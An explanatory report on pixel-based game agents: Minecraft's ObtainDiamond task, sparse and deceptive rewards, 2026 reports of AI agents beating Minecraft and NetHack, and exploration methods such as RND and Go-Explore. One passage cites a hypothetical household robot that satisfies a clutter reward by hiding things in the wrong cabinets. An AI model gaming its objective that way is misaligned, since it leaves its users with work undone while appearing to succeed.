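# Forecasting the progress of pixel-based agents on sparse-reward open-world tasks

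## What is a pixel-based agent, and why is a diamond in Minecraft hard to learn?

A pixel-based agent is a computer program that plays a video game and sees only the image on the screen. Researchers have long tested such agents in Minecraft, a three-dimensional game in which players dig up materials from a landscape of cubic blocks, turn them into tools, and use the tools to reach better materials. The game sets no single objective, but players recognise landmarks such as the first diamond and, much later, the defeat of the Ender Dragon, which ends the main story. These landmarks are useful for measuring progress because each is easy to verify and takes a long run of mostly correct actions. Forecasters can also ask when an agent will reach the next one.

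A pixel-based agent playing Minecraft has only the image on its screen to go on. Twenty times a second, it must choose which keys to press and how far to move the mouse. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent of this kind built at the AI company OpenAI. Its image measured 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest size at which the researchers could still make out the game's menus. It had 20 buttons and 121 possible mouse movements, which gives more than 100 million combinations per frame, although many have the same effect (a player who presses forward and back together stands still).

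### The terms of reinforcement learning

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as repeated trial and error by which an agent learns to maximise a numerical signal, the *reward*. Each image the agent receives is an *observation*, and each choice of keys and mouse movement is an *action*. One attempt at the task is an *episode*. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed so far into a probability for each possible action. After every action the environment returns a reward, which in Minecraft is nearly always zero.

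Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return from time step t is then

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

and the sum runs to the end of the episode. With γ = 1 all rewards count equally. A lower γ makes the return easier to estimate, at the price of short sight. Baker and colleagues used 0.999, which looks close to 1 but at 20 actions a second is not. A reward 1,000 actions away, or 50 seconds, counts for 37 per cent of its value, and a reward 10,000 actions away for about 0.0045 per cent. Human players, the same researchers report, often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after they have made the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. For an agent that has just made the pickaxe, the diamond barely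 figures in the return.

### The ObtainDiamond task

Much of the research on getting diamonds in Minecraft uses or adapts a task called ObtainDiamond. It comes from *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019), a collection of Minecraft environments and recorded human play. The agent starts at a random place in a randomly generated world with an empty inventory. The episode ends when the agent obtains a diamond, when it dies, or after 18,000 frames, which is 15 minutes at 20 frames a second.

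The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, along with numbers that give how many of each relevant item it carries and which tool it holds. ObtainDiamond agents are therefore not purely pixel-based. Some of their controls also differ from a human player's, since a single command crafts or smelts an item, while a human would open a menu and drag items with the mouse. MineRL's *General Information* documentation page lists twelve rewarded items, and the agent earns points for each one only the first time it obtains it.

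| Item | How a player gets it | Reward | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Hit a tree | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | Craft from a log | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | Craft from planks | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft at the table from planks and sticks | 8 | 19 |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone with the wooden pickaxe | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | Craft at a table from cobblestone | 32 | 67 |
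| Stone pickaxe | Craft at a table from cobblestone and sticks | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | Mine with the stone pickaxe | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt the ore in the furnace | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft at a table from ingots and sticks | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | Mine with the iron pickaxe | 1,024 | 1,571 |

The order is nearly fixed, except that the stick and the crafting table can swap places, and the furnace can come at any point between the cobblestone and the iron ingot. The diamond is worth almost two thirds of the points.

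Estimates of how long a practised human needs to get a diamond vary. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Scheller, Schraner and Vogel, 2020) puts it at less than 15 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives about 20 minutes, but it cites Baker and colleagues, whose figure is for a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and more crafting. The players Baker and colleagues hired got a diamond within ten minutes in 15 per cent of their attempts. The human recordings that Scheller and colleagues scored averaged 1,004 points out of 1,571, which is possible only if between 45 and 64 per cent of the games ended with a diamond. So the 15-minute limit is fair to a good player but not generous, and an agent that succeeded every time would be doing better than these players did.

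### What the agent cannot see and cannot memorise

The image leaves out most of the world. Diamonds lie underground behind rock, and the crafting table that the agent put down a minute ago may be behind it. Two stretches of tunnel can look identical at different depths, even though the agent should dig down in one and search sideways in the other. Under this partial observation, the current image does not determine the state of the game, so the policy also has to use earlier images. It gives a probability π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) for the action a at step t, given all the observations o up to then. Scheller and colleagues handled this with a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one frame to the next but loses any information the summary drops, such as the way back to the furnace.

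Memorising a route does not help either. A program can win a game with fixed levels by replaying key presses that worked once, but every ObtainDiamond episode takes place in a new world, so the agent has to learn what trees, stone and ore look like in general and how to search for them. Chance also plays a larger part than in most games, because one world may put the player in a forest above a cave and another on a bare plain. *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021), the proposal for the first contest on this task, describes diamonds as two to ten times rarer than other ores. A forecaster can therefore learn little from a single success about how often an agent succeeds. The organisers of the 2021 contest scored each agent by its average over 100 episodes (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022, *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*).

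### Rare rewards and the problem of credit

Rewards in ObtainDiamond are sparse, with at most 12 of the 18,000 frames in an episode bringing one. Even so, the task is easier than the version that came with the original MineRL recordings, in which the agent earned one point for the diamond and nothing before it. The agent still goes through long stretches without a reward. Baker and colleagues estimate that a player needs roughly 11 pieces of cobblestone on the way to a diamond pickaxe, but ObtainDiamond rewards only the first.

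When a reward comes, the learning algorithm has to identify which earlier actions contributed to it. Suppose an agent makes an iron pickaxe at frame 9,000. The 256 points arrive just after the crafting command, but the pickaxe also depended on wood the agent chopped minutes earlier and on a decision to save its last sticks. The agent also took thousands of steps, turns and jumps that made no difference. One episode isn't enough to tell the useful actions from the rest, so the algorithm has to compare many episodes that did and did not lead to a pickaxe. Early in training, hardly any episodes lead to one. Penalties raise the same difficulty. Guss and colleagues point out that agents are slow to learn to cope with water because so many actions lie between entering it and drowning.

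### The odds of one log

All of this depends on the agent reaching some reward by accident, since an algorithm that starts from random behaviour has nothing else to learn from. Even the first item on the list is hard to get this way. To break a log loose with bare hands, a player must hold the attack button for about three seconds, or 60 frames. Letting go erases the damage to the block.

An agent that presses "attack" with probability ½ in each frame, independently of the frame before, will almost never collect a log, even if it starts in front of a tree and its view never drifts. A log takes 60 consecutive frames of pressing, and Baker and colleagues calculate the chance of this in any given 60 frames as (½)⁶⁰, or about one in 1.2 × 10¹⁸. Such a run could start at 17,941 frames in an episode, so the chance of a log per episode is at most 17,941 × (½)⁶⁰, or about one in 64 trillion. At 15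 minutes an episode, the expected wait is at least 1.8 billion years of game time.

One log is not enough, however. Baker and colleagues count five for everything up to a diamond pickaxe. When several events must all happen, their probabilities multiply:

P(all n steps) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Five logs in immediate succession then have a chance of (½)³⁰⁰. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as two variations show.

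| Assumption about the random agent | One log at the first try | Five logs in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presses "attack" with probability ½ in every frame | 1 in 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Presses "attack" with probability 0.9 in every frame | 1 in 556 | 1 in 53 trillion |
| Chooses with probability ½, but only once every eight frames | 1 in 256 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |

An agent that modestly favours the right button, or makes decisions less often, goes from practically never collecting a log to collecting one many times a day. Neither change is enough to complete the longer chain. The table also shows why two diamond results may not be comparable, since slightly easier controls can make the first step fifteen orders of magnitude more likely. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* made blocks easier to break because a policy that picks its actions partly at random has trouble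 holding a key down.

Experiments support the arithmetic, at least in direction. Baker and colleagues trained a network from random starting weights, using a human player's controls, for up to about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, and it never learned to collect logs reliably. (It occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves, a route the coin-flip model omits.) The same researchers got much further by starting from human play. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues, 2021) tested a standard algorithm, deep Q-learning, on ObtainDiamond with simplified actions and one decision every eight frames. These changes lowered the first obstacle, but learning stalled at the next few. The agent averaged 3.8 points, a little more than a log and planks are worth, and its best episode reached 35, the score for getting as far as cobblestone.

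### When the nearest reward points the wrong way

The usual remedy for sparse reward is to reward intermediate steps, as ObtainDiamond does. But an agent rewarded for one step can learn a habit that makes the next step harder, and researchers call such a reward deceptive. Baker and colleagues found a clear case in their own reward scheme. An agent has just made a wooden pickaxe at its crafting table, and the next reward is for cobblestone. The quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down right there. But the reward after that is for a stone pickaxe, which the agent can only make at a crafting table, and it has left its table on the surface. A good player spends a few seconds picking up the table before digging and takes it along.

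Suppose an agent receives the ObtainDiamond rewards, has a discount factor of 0.999 and spends three seconds picking up the table before digging for cobblestone. The delay reduces the present value of the cobblestone from 16 points to about 15.1, but having the table lets the agent make the furnace and the stone pickaxe, which are worth 64 points together. The delay is clearly worthwhile for an agent that regularly makes stone pickaxes. An agent that has never made one has experienced only the loss of 0.9 points, so training pushes it towards digging at once. As it gets better at that, it will less often be next to a table with cobblestone in hand.

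Deceptive reward differs from a reward for the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot told to minimise visible clutter, which could comply by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. Its designers have misdescribed what they want. In the Minecraft case the reward is for the right thing, since a stone pickaxe does require cobblestone and an agent that maximised the total return would pick up the table. The difficulty is in learning to do so through small improvements, each of which has to increase the return on its own.

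### From the diamond to the Ender Dragon

The diamond comes early in a complete game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes the rest of the route, which the agents completed by writing code. With a diamond pickaxe, the player can mine obsidian to build a Nether portal, which leads to a second dimension. There the player finds a fortress and kills creatures called blazes, whose rods yield blaze powder. Other creatures, called Endermen, drop ender pearls. The powder and pearls combine into Eyes of Ender, and the agents used twelve in their run. A thrown Eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure with an End portal that the Eyes activate. The portal leads to a third dimension, where the player has to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon and then kill the dragon.

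## Has AI already beaten Minecraft, and what counts as doing it from pixels?

AI agents have killed the Ender Dragon, and three projects had reported doing so by mid-October 2026. In the best-documented project, the agents played by reading text and writing programs, and never received an image of the game. No agent has killed the dragon in a documented run using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Whether AI has beaten Minecraft therefore depends on what the agent could see and do, and the three projects differ on most of these points.

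### Four agents and a code interface

The best-documented run is by Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who put four AI agents into a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the dragon. Each agent was a copy of the same general-purpose coding agent, running on the model Gemini 4 Argon, and controlled one player through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. Mineflayer is a *code interface*, meaning that it reports the game's state as data and carries out commands such as walking to a point, digging out a block or crafting an item. An agent would write a short JavaScript program, for example to walk somewhere and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, then run it, read the text it returned and write the next one. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. Each player had a program running only about 40 per cent of the time, and its agent spent the rest reading results,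 thinking and writing code.

The game ran in survival mode on Easy difficulty, with cheat commands disabled and a random world. The agents read only one paragraph about the game, which named the goal, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode and let them divide the work themselves. Their other instructions were the same as for any coding job: check the result of each action, build reusable tools, keep notes in a shared memory and report honestly. A fifth agent monitored the session for cheating and found none. The researchers could stop the run but never intervened.

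The dragon died 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program started.

| Step | Time into the run | Time since the step before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stone tools | 0 h 06 min | 0 h 06 min |
| Iron tools and a bucket | 0 h 14 min | 0 h 08 min |
| Flint and steel, for lighting the portal | 1 h 04 min | 0 h 50 min |
| Nether portal | 1 h 42 min | 0 h 38 min |
| Nether fortress | 2 h 57 min | 1 h 15 min |
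| Ender pearls | 3 h 06 min | 0 h 09 min |
| Blaze rods | 4 h 17 min | 1 h 11 min |
| Eyes of Ender | 10 h 43 min | 6 h 26 min |
| End portal lit in the stronghold | 13 h 17 min | 2 h 34 min |
| Arrival in the End | 13 h 33 min | 0 h 16 min |
| All ten crystals destroyed | 26 h 34 min | 13 h 01 min |
| Dragon killed | 27 h 14 min | 0 h 40 min |

Two of the twelve steps took 71 per cent of the time. The stretch from bare hands to a diamond, which most Minecraft research has worked on, was quick by comparison. The team had iron tools in about the length of one ObtainDiamond episode, and diamonds within two hours.

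The Eyes of Ender took so long because the agents kept losing the ingredients. One agent burned to death carrying twelve pieces of blaze powder, and a fireball from a Ghast, a flying creature of the Nether, destroyed a pile of dropped items. The agents had less trouble getting the pearls. An Enderman teleports towards a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall, so the agents waited in shelters with ceilings two blocks high, which Endermen could not enter. To find the stronghold, one agent threw two Eyes from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines crossed. The calculated point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the portal room. On the way there, the agent carrying all twelve Eyes drowned, and a teammate picked them up two and a half minutes before they would have vanished.

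The fight in the End then took up half of the run, and the dragon killed the players 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, after more than seven hours of fighting, one agent finally pointed out that the crystals on top of the obsidian pillars were restoring the dragon to full health. Most experienced players know this, and Gemini 4 Argon's training data very probably included it, since Faldor and colleagues describe the model as knowing a great deal about Minecraft. That did not guarantee that the agents would use the fact in time. They then spent another four hours and forty minutes destroying the ten crystals, stacking dirt to climb beside each pillar, punching the crystal and digging their way back down. When the dragon died, the player who killed it had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

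The server log recorded the win. By then the agents had run 2,783 programs, 22 per cent of which ended in an error, and their players had died 605 times, mostly to monsters. The model calls up to that point had cost about $520 at Gemini 4 Argon's introductory list price, or $1,040 at the standard price.

The same researchers cite a median human time of 45 hours for the main story and a human record of under seven minutes in a random world. The 45 hours are not a fair comparison, however, because four players at 27 hours each add up to about 109 player-hours.

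### What the code interface supplied

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge how much Mineflayer helped. Through it, the agents could read exactly which blocks and creatures were around them, including blocks behind solid rock. This makes diamonds much easier to find. A sphere with a radius of 16 blocks contains about 17,000 blocks, and a person standing in a tunnel sees only the surface of the nearest ones. A program can get the coordinates of every ore in that sphere. An add-on to Mineflayer also planned routes around obstacles, which human players do by eye.

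The agents also had help in the End, where they read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current phase of behaviour. One of their rules was to approach the dragon only while it was perched. A pixel-based agent would have to work out from the image what the dragon was doing, while turning to keep it in view and staying away from the edge of the island.

The researchers conclude that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder". This is plausible, but it is a judgement, because they did not run the same agents from the screen. They also did not test the agents without access to the hidden blocks or the route planner, so this run doesn't show how much each helped. The agents had a web search tool too, but they probably did not use it to look up a strategy. None of their programs made a network request, and neither their chat nor the fifth agent's report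 mentions a web source. This evidence is indirect, because the search tool was separate from the programs.

### Two dragon kills from September 2026

Faldor and colleagues say their run is, as far as they know, the first autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents using only the standard Mineflayer library, with no world scouted in advance and no other game-specific tools written by people. They need these conditions because two community projects they cite had also reported killing the dragon.

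In the first of these, by a developer called AI Bengineering, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 killed the dragon alone on 15 September 2026. It played on Normal difficulty, where monsters do more damage than on Easy. But it acted by calling 37 high-level tools made for Minecraft, which contain procedures the agent would otherwise have had to work out, so some of the skill in the run came from whoever wrote the tools. The Gemini agents had to write and debug their own procedures but played on an easier setting with four players. Each run was harder in some respects, and there is no agreed way to weigh a difficulty level against a set of tools.

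The other project, by R. Malde, paired a planner with a model that selects actions. It used a fixed *seed*, the number from which Minecraft generates a world, chosen from those speedrunners use. It also ran on Peaceful difficulty, where most hostile creatures do not appear. This prevents many deaths, but it also removes blazes, and with them the usual way to get Eyes of Ender. A well-chosen seed can get around this, because in a very few worlds the End portal already has every Eye in place. Faldor and colleagues do not say whether this was such a world. If it was, the project skipped the steps that took the Gemini team from its third hour to its eleventh. They also do not say what the action-selection model received as input, so we cannot count the project as a win from pixels based on their description.

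### A win in NetHack through a text terminal

An AI agent also beat NetHack, another long game, that month. NetHack is a dungeon game, first released in 1987, in which letters and symbols on a text screen represent walls, monsters and objects. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back up and offer it on an altar, which players call *ascending*. If the character dies, the player has to start a new game. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra ascended after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded ascension by an agent built on a language model.

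People play NetHack through a text terminal too, so an agent that reads the terminal is close to a human player's position, whereas the Gemini agents received data that no Minecraft player sees. NetHack also waits for the player's next move, so an agent loses nothing in the game by thinking slowly.

In January 2026 Kenny expected a win to depend on a person building the *harness* with great care. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The model still had another kind of human help, because Kenny describes the run as "open book, including the source". A player who can consult a game's source code can look up things that others learn by dying.

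The character was a dwarven Valkyrie, a role that players recommend to beginners. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) dismiss the earlier wins by bots and AI models, including GPT-6 Astra's, as narrow escapes that relied on lucky seeds and easy roles. They work at Antithesis, a software-testing company, and are promoting its product, but they identify a real difference between winning once and winning dependably. Their own system searches the game's possible states for a winning sequence of moves, and finds one within five minutes on nearly 80 per cent of seeds. That figure doesn't measure how often it could win in a single life, where no mistake can be undone.

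The same researchers describe an earlier bot that shows how different winning can be from what people mean by playing well. In 2019 a program called SWAGGINZZZ won as a Tourist, a notoriously weak character, by predicting the output of the game's random number generator and choosing its moves accordingly. The win was valid under the server's rules, and the developers soon closed the loophole.

### The conditions that define a milestone

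These cases suggest a list of what a milestone report must specify before anyone can compare it with another or use it in a forecast. Most of the items are *interface conditions*, which cover what the agent can see and do, what information it has, and whether the game pauses while it selects an action. The others concern the game world and the rules for counting results.

| Condition | What to specify | Gemini 4 Argon's dragon run |
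| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations | Image, text or data | Text returned by programs, no image |
| Extra state | Facts about the game that a player could not see | Blocks behind rock, the dragon's phase of behaviour |
| Controls | Native controls (a human player's keyboard and mouse actions) or commands | Commands, with automatic route planning |
| Game clock | Whether the game waits, and any time limit | The game kept running |
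| Difficulty | The game's setting, and any changes to its rules | Easy |
| Seed | Random or chosen in advance | Random |
| Prior knowledge | What the model already knows and may look up | Extensive knowledge of Minecraft and Mineflayer, a web search tool |
| Human data | Recorded play, or tools and strategies that people wrote for the game | No game-specific tools or strategy beyond Mineflayer |
| Memory across deaths | What survives when a player dies | The world, stored items, notes and code |
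| Number of attempts | Every launch, including the failures | One launch |
| Success rate | Wins divided by attempts | One win, rate unknown |

The run spanned about 81 Minecraft days of 20 minutes each, or 27 hours, so the game did not pause during model calls. The four agents made roughly 24,000 calls, or one per agent every 16 seconds. In that time, a pixel-based agent running at 20 frames a second has to choose keys and mouse movements more than 300 times. The Gemini agents could call the model so infrequently because their programs kept acting between calls.

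Pausing the game is another way to close the gap. The technology site Notebookcheck describes how an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, using a tool that froze the game while the model planned its next moves, then ran them in real time. Pausing may matter little in a puzzle game, but in a fight with the dragon it would turn a test of reactions into a test of planning. Two results that differ only in whether the game was paused should therefore count as different milestones.

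A single attempt can include many deaths if players are allowed to respawn. Faldor and colleagues won on their first launch, but that launch contained 605 deaths, one per player about every 11 minutes. In ObtainDiamond a death ends the episode, and in NetHack it ends the game. The Gemini agents returned to the same world, with their portals, bridges and chests still in place, and kept what they had learned. For example, nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items, and code with the fix appears in 655 of the later programs. The agents also jumped into the void deliberately to leave the End quickly. With one life each, they would have had to play far more cautiously, and the run provides little evidence that they could.

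A single success also leaves the success rate wide open. If a setup wins each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one win in n attempts is

P(at least one win) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that wins one game of NetHack in ten has a 27 per cent chance of winning at least once in three attempts, so GPT-6 Astra's result is compatible with quite a low success rate. The attempts may also not have been independent, if the model improved its harness between them. Similarly, a setup that kills the dragon only one time in five could succeed on its first launch. Publication bias makes a single reported success even weaker evidence, because people seldom write about failed launches. Faldor and colleagues at least disclose that theirs was the first launch, and they say that one run cannot show how reliable the setup is.

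It would be feasible to measure the success rate with a hundred launches, which would cost about $52,000 at the introductory price if each cost as much as the first. The standard error would be at most five percentage points. Until then, a forecaster should treat "an agent has killed the dragon" and "agents can kill the dragon" as separate claims.

### What the main Minecraft tests provide and score

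Standard tests should fix these conditions in advance, but some fix more of them than others. ObtainDiamond, described above, fixes most of them. MineDojo, which Fan and colleagues published in 2022, is a large collection of Minecraft tasks. According to Faldor and colleagues, its most ambitious goals included defeating the Ender Dragon, bare-handed and in a fresh world. MCU (Minecraft Universe), by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, is a set of 3,452 short tasks that testers can combine into longer ones.

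| Test | What the agent receives | Controls | What it scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MineRL ObtainDiamond | Image of 64 by 64 pixels, item counts, the tool in hand | Movement and camera, single commands for crafting and smelting | Points for the first of each of twelve items, within 15 minutes and one life |
| MineDojo's dragon goal | Image, with data on the inventory, position and nearby blocks available | Movement and camera, single commands for crafting | Whether the agent defeats the dragon |
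| MCU tasks | Image | Keyboard and mouse | Quality of play on each task, graded from a recording by a model that reads images and text |

MCU comes closest to play from pixels, but its tasks are mostly short, and a forecaster can't infer from a good average on them how often an agent would complete a long chain of tasks. MineDojo has the right end point but specifies fewer of the conditions. The Gemini run met MineDojo's goal, taken literally, because the agents started bare-handed in a fresh world, but they played outside MineDojo's software and with a view of the game that MineDojo's designers did not plan for. ObtainDiamond has the firmest rules of the three, so its results are the easiest to compare across years, but it stops at a point the Gemini team passed within two hours.

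### When the dragon counts as killed from pixels

A strict definition requires a pixel-based agent that acts only through native controls. Such an agent may still use the player's coordinates if it reads them from the image, since Minecraft can display them on the screen at the press of a key. Speedrunners use these coordinates to locate strongholds, much as the Gemini agent did. An agent doesn't meet the definition if its harness passes it the coordinates as text, which can make a large difference for a model that reads text well and images badly.

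By that definition, no AI agent has beaten Minecraft on any difficulty in any documented run as of December 2026. Agents with a code interface have beaten it in a random world on Easy, using only programs they wrote themselves. One agent with game-specific tools written by people has beaten it on Normal. A planner and an action-selection model have also beaten it, on a seed fixed in advance and with most monsters switched off. No one has published a success rate for the Gemini setup, so it is unknown whether AI can beat Minecraft reliably, even with code.

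AI agents have, however, obtained diamonds. In 2022, Baker and colleagues' agent made diamond pickaxes working from the screen image and using the game's native controls, after learning from recorded human play. A year later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reported an agent that obtained diamonds without any human recordings, but this agent also received data such as its inventory, and the researchers had made blocks easier to break.

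## How do agents find rewards that random play never reaches?

Before researchers turned to Minecraft, they tested exploration methods mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, a two-dimensional game for the Atari 2600 console. The player explores underground rooms full of traps, collecting keys and treasure, and the first level alone has 24 rooms. This work produced two methods that matter for Minecraft. The first rewards the agent for seeing something new, and the second records places the agent has reached so that it can go back and continue from there.

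### Why early agents scored nothing

In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come from a key in the first room. To reach it, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chances of these steps multiply, as in Minecraft, and random play gets the key about once in half a million steps, according to Salimans and Chen's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). These are much better odds than a random Minecraft player has of collecting a log. Even so, *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recounts that deep Q-learning, which Kanervisto and colleagues later tried on ObtainDiamond, scored 0 after 200 million frames. At four frames per decision, that is 50 million steps, in which a purely random player would have found the key about a hundred times. That is very little reward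 to learn from, and an agent that mostly follows its own untrained policy may find less.

Exploration was therefore only part of the problem. Later algorithms reached about 2,500 points reliably without any special exploration method, but then they stalled.

### Paying the agent for novelty

An exploration bonus replaces the game's reward e with a sum:

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

where i is high when the agent reaches something unfamiliar. The simplest bonus counts visits and pays in proportion to 1/√N for a state the agent has visited N times. This fails on images, because the exact same image seldom appears twice and N is nearly always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced N with an estimate. Their model gives an image the probability ρ, and ρ′ after seeing it once more. The estimated count is

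N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If an image appeared once in 100 past frames, ρ is 1/100 and ρ′ is 2/101, and the formula gives exactly 1. The advantage is that the model also gives some probability to images that only resemble earlier ones, so they no longer all count as new. With this bonus, the agent explored 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run scored 6,600 points.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a simpler way to measure novelty. Random network distillation (RND) passes each image through two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns the image into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same image always gives the same list. Training adjusts a predictor network f̂ to reproduce these lists for the images the agent has seen. The bonus is the predictor's error on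 the image that follows the action:

iₜ = ‖f̂(oₜ₊₁) − f(oₜ₊₁)‖²

Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs similar to their training data, so a large error on an image suggests that the agent has seen few like it. As the agent keeps returning to a room, the error and the bonus shrink, which makes other rooms more attractive. The researchers also counted bonuses the agent could earn after dying. Otherwise, a risky jump towards a secret room could lose it all future bonuses, and it would become too cautious.

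The RND agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. It took nearly 2 billion frames, or about a year of play at 60 frames a second. Not all of the progress since 2016 came from better bonuses, however. When *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) put several bonuses on the same base agent, the older estimated counts did as well as the newer methods, at about 5,000 points. (That test used the RND bonus without the other techniques from the original work.)

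The agent trained with RND also favored immediate rewards over later ones. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and opening a door uses up the key. The final room lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening either one gives an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues report that their agent rarely found this strategy. The rewards for the easier doors are deceptive in the same way as the cobblestone that draws a Minecraft agent away from its crafting table.

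### The noisy television

Researchers use a thought experiment to explain another weakness of rewarding prediction errors. Suppose an agent earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next image, and it finds a television showing random static. It can never learn to predict the static, so it can collect bonuses forever by watching it.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran this experiment in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a single reward at the far end. Agents without a bonus never reached it, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some runs eventually reached the reward.

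This can also happen without a television. In Montezuma's Revenge, researchers usually make the game randomly repeat the agent's last action, so that the agent cannot win by memorising key presses. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next image scored 400 points. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would cross the boundary.

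RND avoids this trap because the target network's output depends only on the image, not on chance. It can still go wrong where new images never run out. Hou, An and Du (2025) call this problem still open in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. When they gave agents in a simple driving task an extra control that produced random observations, the share of the task's states that RND visited fell from 45.5 to 28 per cent.

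Their own method, Learning Progress Monitoring, pays for improvement in prediction:

iₜ = (expected error before the model's last update) − (error now)

Static produces no reward on average, because updating the model doesn't improve its predictions of static. Coverage in the driving task fell only from 76.5 to 67 per cent, and the method also visited the most states in a 3D maze with noise. It started scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million.

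### Going back before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that bonuses fail for two reasons. An agent can use up the bonus near a promising area, drift elsewhere and never come back, which they call detachment. It can also fail to get back because the random actions it takes for exploration knock it off course on the way, which they call derailment. Their method, Go-Explore, separates the return from the exploration:

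1. The program shrinks each image and reduces its shades of grey. Images that then look the same form a *cell*. An archive stores, for each cell, a saved game state and the best sequence of actions that led there.
2. The program picks a cell, with a preference for less explored ones, and restores its saved state.
3. From there the agent takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous one 95 per cent of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction. New cells, and better routes to old ones, go into the archive.
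4. Once the archive contains high-scoring routes, a neural network learns to play from them.

Step 4 is necessary because a stored route is only a list of key presses, and one chance event can ruin it. The training method comes from Salimans and Chen, who used it with a single recorded human game. The agent starts near the end of the route, where it needs only a few correct actions to earn the reward. Each time it does about as well as the recording often enough, the starting point moves back a little, until the agent plays from the beginning. In a toy problem where one of two actions at every step is fatal, this cuts the time needed for N steps from the order of 2ᴺ to the order of N², or from about a million to 400 for 20 steps.

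A policy trained this way can still be fragile. Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 in the unaltered game but about 10,000 when the game repeated a quarter of the agent's actions. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore included such repeats both in training and in the tests that produced their scores.

| Method | Score in Montezuma's Revenge | Restores saved states in training | Domain knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
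| Deep Q-learning, 2015 | 0 | No | No |
| Estimated counts, 2016 | 6,600 (best run) | No | No |
| RND, 2018 | 8,152 | No | No |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | 43,791 | Yes | No |
| Go-Explore, walking back | 97,728 | No | Yes |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | 1,731,645 | Yes | Yes |

Domain knowledge here means that people chose what defines a cell: the level, the room, the player's position and the keys held. Small hand-written programs read these facts from the image. Holding another key therefore puts the player in a different cell, but the position of a moving skull makes no difference. In the later version of the method, domain knowledge raised the score about fortyfold, past the human record of 1.2 million. The first version, *Go-Explore* (2019), scored 43,763 without domain knowledge and 666,474 with it, so the later refinements helped mainly in runs with domain knowledge.

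Restoring a saved state requires software that can copy everything about the game, including what the player cannot see, and reload it at will. An Atari emulator can do this, but a physical robot or a shared live server cannot. Restoring is needed only during training, because the finished policy plays from the start of the game. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses a trained policy to return to the chosen cell instead of restoring a saved state. That version scored 97,728 points with domain knowledge, so comparing its score with the 43,791 does not show how returning this way affects performance.

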